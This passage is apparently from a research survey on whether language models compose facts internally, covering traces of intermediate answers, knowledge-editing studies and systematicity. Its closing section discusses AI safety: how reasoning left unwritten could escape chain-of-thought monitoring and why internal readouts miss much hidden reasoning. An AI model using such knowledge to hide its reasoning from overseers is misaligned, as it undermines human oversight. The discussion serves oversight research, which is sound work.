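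The choice of questions could matter more. A shortcut lets a model answer correctly without computing f(x), so removing shortcuts should strengthen the link between trace and accuracy. This may have contributed to the SOCRATES result. Applying the same Patchscope to the SOCRATES comparison set, which still contains the shortcuts, could test this.

Another difference is that Khandelwal and Pavlick averaged the trace over correct answers only, while the SOCRATES analysis and the interference scores were not limited to correct answers. This could explain part of the disagreement, and measuring the trace for every question where the model knows both facts would be an easy way to test it.

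Lu and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the unit of comparison makes a difference. They correlated interference with accuracy for single questions, for whole tasks, and for groups of questions with similar interference scores. The table gives r² for each, calculated from their reported correlations.

| Model | Single questions | Whole tasks | Groups with similar interference |
|---|---|---|---|
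| Llama 3 3B | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.73–0.78 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

The table gives a range for Llama 3 3B because the paper reports two slightly different correlations. The values in the last column are so high because averaging over a group removes most of the differences between individual questions. With only two groups, r² would always be 1. These figures show that average accuracy falls fairly steadily as interference rises, but they can't be compared with the r² of 0.22 across Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks.

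The column for whole tasks is the closest match. Its version of the score compares sets of directions for entire tasks, and only the result for Llama 3 3B is statistically significant. The reported p-value implies about 24 tasks for that model, which puts the size of r between roughly 0.27 and 0.81. Khandelwal and Pavlick's value of 0.47 for the same model is well within this range. Interference may be a better guide to a task's accuracy than the trace is, but the two results are also consistent with equally strong links to accuracy.

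Geometric measures aren't a better guide to accuracy in general. Khandelwal and Pavlick's geometric measure, how well a translation fits a task, had an r² of only 0.10 with accuracy in Llama 3 3B. Interference may do better because it reflects both hops, while a trace of an intermediate answer such as Boyne is evidence only about the first.

Ye and colleagues provide the best test of this difference. In their small models, clustering and the success of vector swaps followed accuracy during training more closely than decodability did. That comparison holds the model and the questions fixed, so the kind of measure can matter even when nothing else changes. But the clustering result held only partly in a larger model, and none of the comparisons between large models here holds the questions, the unit and the kind of measure all fixed.

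## What internal measures can show about compositional reasoning

The statement that a model reasons compositionally can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the model answers composed questions correctly | It answers 1971 when asked about *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* | Share of right answers, compositionality gap |
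| Process: the model computes the intermediate answer and uses it | It gets to 1971 by way of John Boyne | Readouts for computing it, interventions for using it |
| Generalisation: the model can combine known facts in new ways | It learns who wrote a new book and can then give the author's birth year | Questions whose combination of facts was absent from training |

A model can be accurate and still generalise badly. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan. The model predicted the next turn extremely well, but it had learned road connections that don't exist. When the researchers forced it to make detours, it produced far fewer valid routes.

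The trace of an intermediate answer is evidence about how a model reaches its final answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick say their test is closest to localism, the idea that a system works out the smaller parts of an expression before the larger ones. Systematicity, the ability to recombine known parts, is a separate aspect of compositionality, so even a perfect readout of Boyne would not show whether the model can combine facts in new ways.

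Generalisation also comes in degrees. Vegner and colleagues use Hadley's 1994 scale for language learners. A learner with weak systematicity can understand new combinations of familiar words if each word has appeared in the same position in training, while one with strong systematicity can also handle words in positions where they have never appeared. By analogy, a model shows weak systematicity when it combines two facts that it has already practised in the roles they now play. Using a fact as a second hop after learning it only in isolation is closer to strong systematicity, and the ordinary small transformers described earlier could not do that.

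### Four combinations of trace and answer

Suppose a model can recall both facts about *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* separately, and researchers look for an internal representation of Boyne while the model answers the question about the year.

If internal measures detect a representation of Boyne, the intermediate entity, and the model's answer is right, composition is the natural explanation. But only an intervention, such as replacing that representation with another person's, can show that the model used it.

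If the model answers correctly but researchers find no trace of the intermediate answer, it may have learned to link the title directly to 1971, or it may represent Boyne in a form the readout misses. The choice of question matters because the model can't learn a direct link if the training text never links the title to the year. In that case, a correct answer without a trace is evidence that the readout missed Boyne.

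If the trace is there but the answer is wrong, the first hop probably succeeded, unless the readout carried out the hop itself. The second hop may have failed, or the model may never have used Boyne. The wrong answer can help distinguish these cases. For example, a model that answers "John Boyne" has stopped after the first hop.

Researchers learn the least from a wrong answer with no internal trace of the correct author. The model may have failed to identify the author, used a faulty direct link, or misunderstood the task and given the year of publication. It may even have composed two facts using the wrong author. If it represents John Grisham and answers 1955, it has completed both hops, but a readout that tests only for Boyne will miss this. Researchers could catch some of these cases by also testing for authors born in the year the model gives.

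### What a weak correlation rules out

The trace correlates only weakly with accuracy, so it is not a good substitute for it. Counting right answers is a better and much easier way to find out which of two tasks a model performs better on.

A weak correlation with accuracy is a poor reason to reject the trace as a measure of process. Suppose one pupil knows from memory that 7 × 8 is 56, and another adds up eight sevens. If both are always right, they get the same marks, so a test that distinguishes their methods shouldn't correlate with those marks. Similarly, if the compositional and direct routes are about equally accurate, a perfect measure of which route a model used would have little correlation with accuracy.

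But this defence also makes the measure harder to test, because a strong correlation can't support it much if a weak one doesn't count against it. The correlation with how well a translation fits the task doesn't solve this problem, because that fit is also a property of the model's vectors. The patching results are better evidence, since the intervention had a stronger effect on questions with a trace.

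Researchers need to pair the measure with a behaviour that should differ between the two routes. A teacher could ask the pupils for 7 × 23, which the pupil who adds can work out but the one who memorised the usual tables can't. For a language model, researchers can change one of the facts or ask for a new combination of facts.

### A test with two models

Two hypothetical models each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions about when a book's author was born. Researchers find an internal trace of the author in 50 of model A's correct answers and 10 of model B's. They then edit each model so that it names a different author for each book, and ask the questions again. A model that identifies the author first should now give the new author's birth year, while one that goes directly from the title to the year should still give the original year.

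The table shows how many of the 60 answers should change to the new author's year under three assumptions.

| Assumption | A, trace (50) | A, no trace (10) | A, total | B, trace (10) | B, no trace (50) | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace identifies the route perfectly | 50 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Answers change for 80% with a trace, 10% without | 40 | 1 | 41 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Answers change for 40%, with or without a trace | 20 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

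The last row would refute the measure, provided the edits worked and could affect the answer to the composed question. The comparison has to be made within each model because the totals can mislead. If editing worked for 68% of A's questions and 22% of B's, regardless of the trace, the totals would again be 41 and 13.

A second test would use new combinations. The researchers could ask which university a book's author attended, using only books that never appear alongside that university in the training text. A good result for B wouldn't refute the measure, even though one might expect A to do better, because B may answer directly where it has learned to and compose where it hasn't.

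The researchers would therefore have to look for the trace again while the models answer the new questions. These questions have no direct link available, so correct answers that aren't guesses should come from composition, and a valid measure should detect the author in nearly all of them. If B answered most of the new questions correctly and the author was still undetectable, the missing traces in its original answers would no longer suggest a direct route. If the author was clearly detectable in A but A usually answered incorrectly, the trace could still indicate that A had completed the first hop, but it would be a poor sign of the ability to combine facts.

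### Editing facts in real models

Researchers have methods for changing single facts in a model, known as knowledge editing. One of the best-known is ROME, short for rank-one model editing, which changes a single feed-forward block. It treats the block's output matrix W as a lookup table that turns a vector k for the subject, such as a book, into a vector that leads the model to the author. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, give the edited matrix as:

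W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v is the vector that leads to the new author, and C summarises the inputs the block normally receives and helps to limit the effect on other facts. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the book now leads to the new author.

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether such changes carry through to multi-hop questions. They built chains of two to four facts from Wikidata and changed one to four of the facts in each. In one chain, the creator of the film character WALL-E works for Pixar, which is based in Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model should now answer "Beijing" when asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator is located. The researchers asked each question in three wordings and counted it as a success if the model answered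 at least one correctly.

| Model | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop accuracy, answering directly | Multi-hop accuracy, writing out steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-J, edited with ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| GPT-J, edited with MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| Vicuna 7B, unedited | – | 30.2% | 36.1% |
| Vicuna 7B, edited with ROME | 99.7% | 6.9% | 12.1% |
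| Vicuna 7B, edited with MEMIT | 95.8% | 4.9% | 6.7% |

MEMIT extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers. With either method, the models recall most of the edited facts but rarely use them in a longer chain.

Direct links that the edits left in place can't fully explain these results, even if the models were using them. In the last column, where the model writes out each step and so has much less need of a direct link, GPT-J still lost half of its accuracy after editing with ROME and more with MEMIT. The edited facts seem fragile, in that the model can give them when asked in a familiar way but often fails to use them elsewhere.

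### How many failures come from shortcuts

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They edited GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with three methods and looked at chains where the edited model answered every single-hop question correctly. If the model still gave the old answer to the multi-hop question, they attributed the failure to a shortcut. They grouped other wrong answers separately.

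Depending on the model and method, at least one wording produced the old answer for 15–24% of the edited chains, and at least one produced a different wrong answer for 39–58%. Shortcuts therefore account for a minority of the failures, which Ju and colleagues put at about 20%. In chains that gave the old answer in all three wordings, the first entity and final answer also tended to appear together more often on Wikipedia, as one would expect if the model linked them directly.

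They also used an internal measure that doesn't require decoding the intermediate answer. For each question, they identified the neurons that contribute most to the right answer, then calculated how many of the neurons important for the single hops were also important for the multi-hop question. A model that composes the hops should reuse many of them. In GPT-J, the overlap was 3.4% for chains whose ends appear together in at most ten places and 2.9% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction and also appeared with two other cut-offs for counting a neuron as important, but both overlaps are so low that the measure is weak evidence about any one question.

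Ju and colleagues then tried switching off neurons important for the multi-hop answers in chains with frequent co-occurrence before making the edits. Old answers became less common in all six combinations of model and method, by 0.5 to 9.6 percentage points, but the share of chains answered correctly changed by only −1.2 to +2.7 points. Weakening a direct route therefore seldom revealed a working compositional one, although switching off the neurons may also have damaged the compositional route.

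### Where the edit is stored

An old answer may also persist because the edit was made at the wrong layer. He, Chen and colleagues tested this on two-hop questions from MQuAKE. They used ROME to edit the same facts at different layers of GPT-J, a 28-layer model, editing the first hop in 240 questions and the second in 359.

| Edited layer | First hop edited: fact recalled | First hop edited: two-hop accuracy | Second hop edited: fact recalled | Second hop edited: two-hop accuracy |
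|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

First-hop edits work best in early layers, partly because the model recalls facts edited there more reliably. As second-hop edits move deeper, the model recalls the new fact less often but uses it more often in two-hop questions. This fits the idea that the model must find the intermediate answer before it looks up the second fact.

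A single failed edit doesn't show which route the model took to its answer. If an edit to a book's author at layer 20 leaves the year unchanged, the model may have gone directly from the title to the year, or it may have looked up the original author in an earlier layer, before the edit could have any effect.

He, Chen and colleagues' solution is to put copies of the new fact in several layers. With six copies, two-hop accuracy for second-hop edits rose to 39.8%, but the model recalled the unedited first hop only 50.1% of the time, down from 75–80% with a single edit. The researchers found that edited models tend to give the edited answer whatever the question is. For a second-hop edit, this can look like successful composition, because the edited answer is also the correct final answer. For example, if an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, a model that says "Spain" too readily will be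 marked correct when asked which country has the world's tallest building, without combining the two facts.

First-hop edits don't have this problem, so they are the better test of whether a trace identifies the compositional route. If the edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, and the question is which country the world's tallest building is in, the right answer is France, which the edit never mentions. Answering "Eiffel Tower" is wrong. With six copies, two-hop accuracy for first-hop edits was 23.3%, lower than with a single copy at layer 5, even though the model recalled the edited fact more often.

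Such a test could work even with today's imperfect edits. Suppose that only 28% of first-hop edits carry through to the final answer when the model composes, about the rate at layer 5, and none do when it answers directly. If the trace identifies the route, about 14 of model A's 60 answers should change to the new author's year, compared with 3 of B's, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. But the researchers would have to use the same kind of edit throughout and check that the model recalls each new fact under different wordings. GPT-J dates from 2021, so the best layers and the rates would probably be different in a current model.

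Some editing methods avoid the problem by splitting the question into written sub-questions. Zhong and colleagues propose one that stores the edits outside the model and checks each tentative answer against them. Its successes aren't evidence about latent reasoning, since the composition takes place in the written text. *Reason-KE++* (2025) argues that the intermediate steps are still hard to check with this approach, so shortcuts can remain.

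### Does a trace predict generalisation?

Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the compositional route to support generalisation better than the direct one. They say they did not test this, but suggest doing so by intervening on the intermediate answer. They reason that a model with separate functions for finding a book's author and an author's birth year can reuse the first to find the author's birthplace. A model that has only learned to go from the title to the year can't reuse that function in the same way.

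*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* provides the closest evidence, from small models. One model answered questions correctly although the intermediate answer did not appear in its middle layers, and it later failed to combine new facts with old ones. A valid measure should detect this kind of difference. But the two models the paper compares were trained on different questions, and that alone may explain the result.

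Other results show that a model can fail to combine information even when that information can be decoded from its vectors. In the small transformers of Ye and colleagues, the intermediate answer was decodable long before the models could answer new combinations. Vegner and colleagues describe a similar 2024 result by Kobayashi and colleagues. A transformer learned tasks generated from a few hidden variables, and the researchers could decode these variables from its vectors, but it still failed on tasks that combined them in unfamiliar ways. The system succeeded when the researchers added a second network that took the decoded variables as input, which suggests that the original transformer had the information but didn't use it.

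The evidence therefore supports a limited version of Khandelwal and Pavlick's expectation. A model that never forms a reusable intermediate answer should do poorly on new combinations, but forming one may not be enough to do well.

### What researchers accept as evidence

Researchers disagree about what would show that a model is compositional. In 2024, McCurdy and colleagues surveyed specialists for *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models*. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, the respondents agreed that existing ways of analysing representations were insufficient for evaluating models, but were divided on whether behavioural tests were sufficient. Most also thought the language models of the time were not good enough at compositional generalisation.

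McCurdy and colleagues define compositional behaviour as a model's tendency to get the whole right when it gets the parts right. The compositionality gap follows the same idea. Vegner and colleagues object that this definition doesn't account for the training data. If nobody knows which combinations a model has seen, a right answer can't show that it can recombine the parts.

They compare the problem to one in psychology. To test whether animals understand "same" and "different", researchers showed them a pair of items and asked them to choose another pair with the same relation. The test was meant to require reasoning about the relation, but some animals succeeded simply by responding to how much variety there was among the items.

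Vegner and colleagues first ask whether a model can pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure. If so, neither success nor failure shows much about the model's representations. When a test does require the ability, success is evidence that the representations are systematic, but confirming this still requires looking inside the model. A model that fails such a test may lack systematic representations, or may have them and be unable to use them.

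Models can also fail because of a benchmark's format. In COGS, which asks models to translate sentences into logical formulas, models did poorly on unfamiliar sentence structures. The same models did much better on a later version that wrote the formulas differently without changing their meaning, so the original scores had understated what they could do.

The direct route does not seriously challenge Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, even though it produces apparently compositional behaviour without a detectable intermediate step. A model can answer a familiar question about a famous book from memory, and Fodor and Pylyshyn never claimed that memory requires composition. A model that reliably handled new combinations without systematic representations of the parts would seriously challenge their view, but failing to find those representations with the logit lens would not be enough to show that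 they are absent.

Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they trained themselves, because the training data of large models is usually unknown. This limit is probably too strict for claims about individual facts, since Balesni and colleagues taught existing models facts about invented people, which the models can't have seen before. It is reasonable for broader claims about how a model handles everything it knows.

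### Overseeing reasoning that isn't written down

The difference between a missing trace and missing reasoning also matters for AI safety. Balesni and colleagues explain that developers can monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans, but this works only if the model has to write down the important steps. It would be reassuring if models couldn't combine even two facts silently, because the complex reasoning needed to cause serious harm would then probably have to be written out too.

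The results don't support relying on written reasoning to show everything important, because the models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Someone who had tested only pairs of invented facts might have concluded that written reasoning does show this.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* notes that latent reasoning is harder to monitor because the computations are opaque. An internal readout can reveal some of the reasoning missing from the text, but finding nothing is weak evidence that no reasoning took place. Suppose a model uses the intermediate answer on 90 of 100 questions, and a readout detects it in 80% of those cases and finds it by chance in 10% of the others. The readout will find nothing for 27 questions, but the model did use the intermediate answer on 18 of them, or two-thirds.

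In practice, finding a model's intermediate steps is harder than in the studies described here. Researchers looking for John Boyne already know he is the right intermediate answer and can look up his rank. Someone overseeing a model may not know which step to look for, and the step may be a plan or a judgement that no single token expresses. A model could also reach a harmful conclusion through an association it learned in training, with no intermediate step to find.

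Balesni and colleagues suggest that two-hop questions may be too simple a stand-in for this problem. They recommend testing oversight as a whole, by having another model monitor AI agents' written reasoning during realistic tasks and measuring how often it catches misbehaviour.
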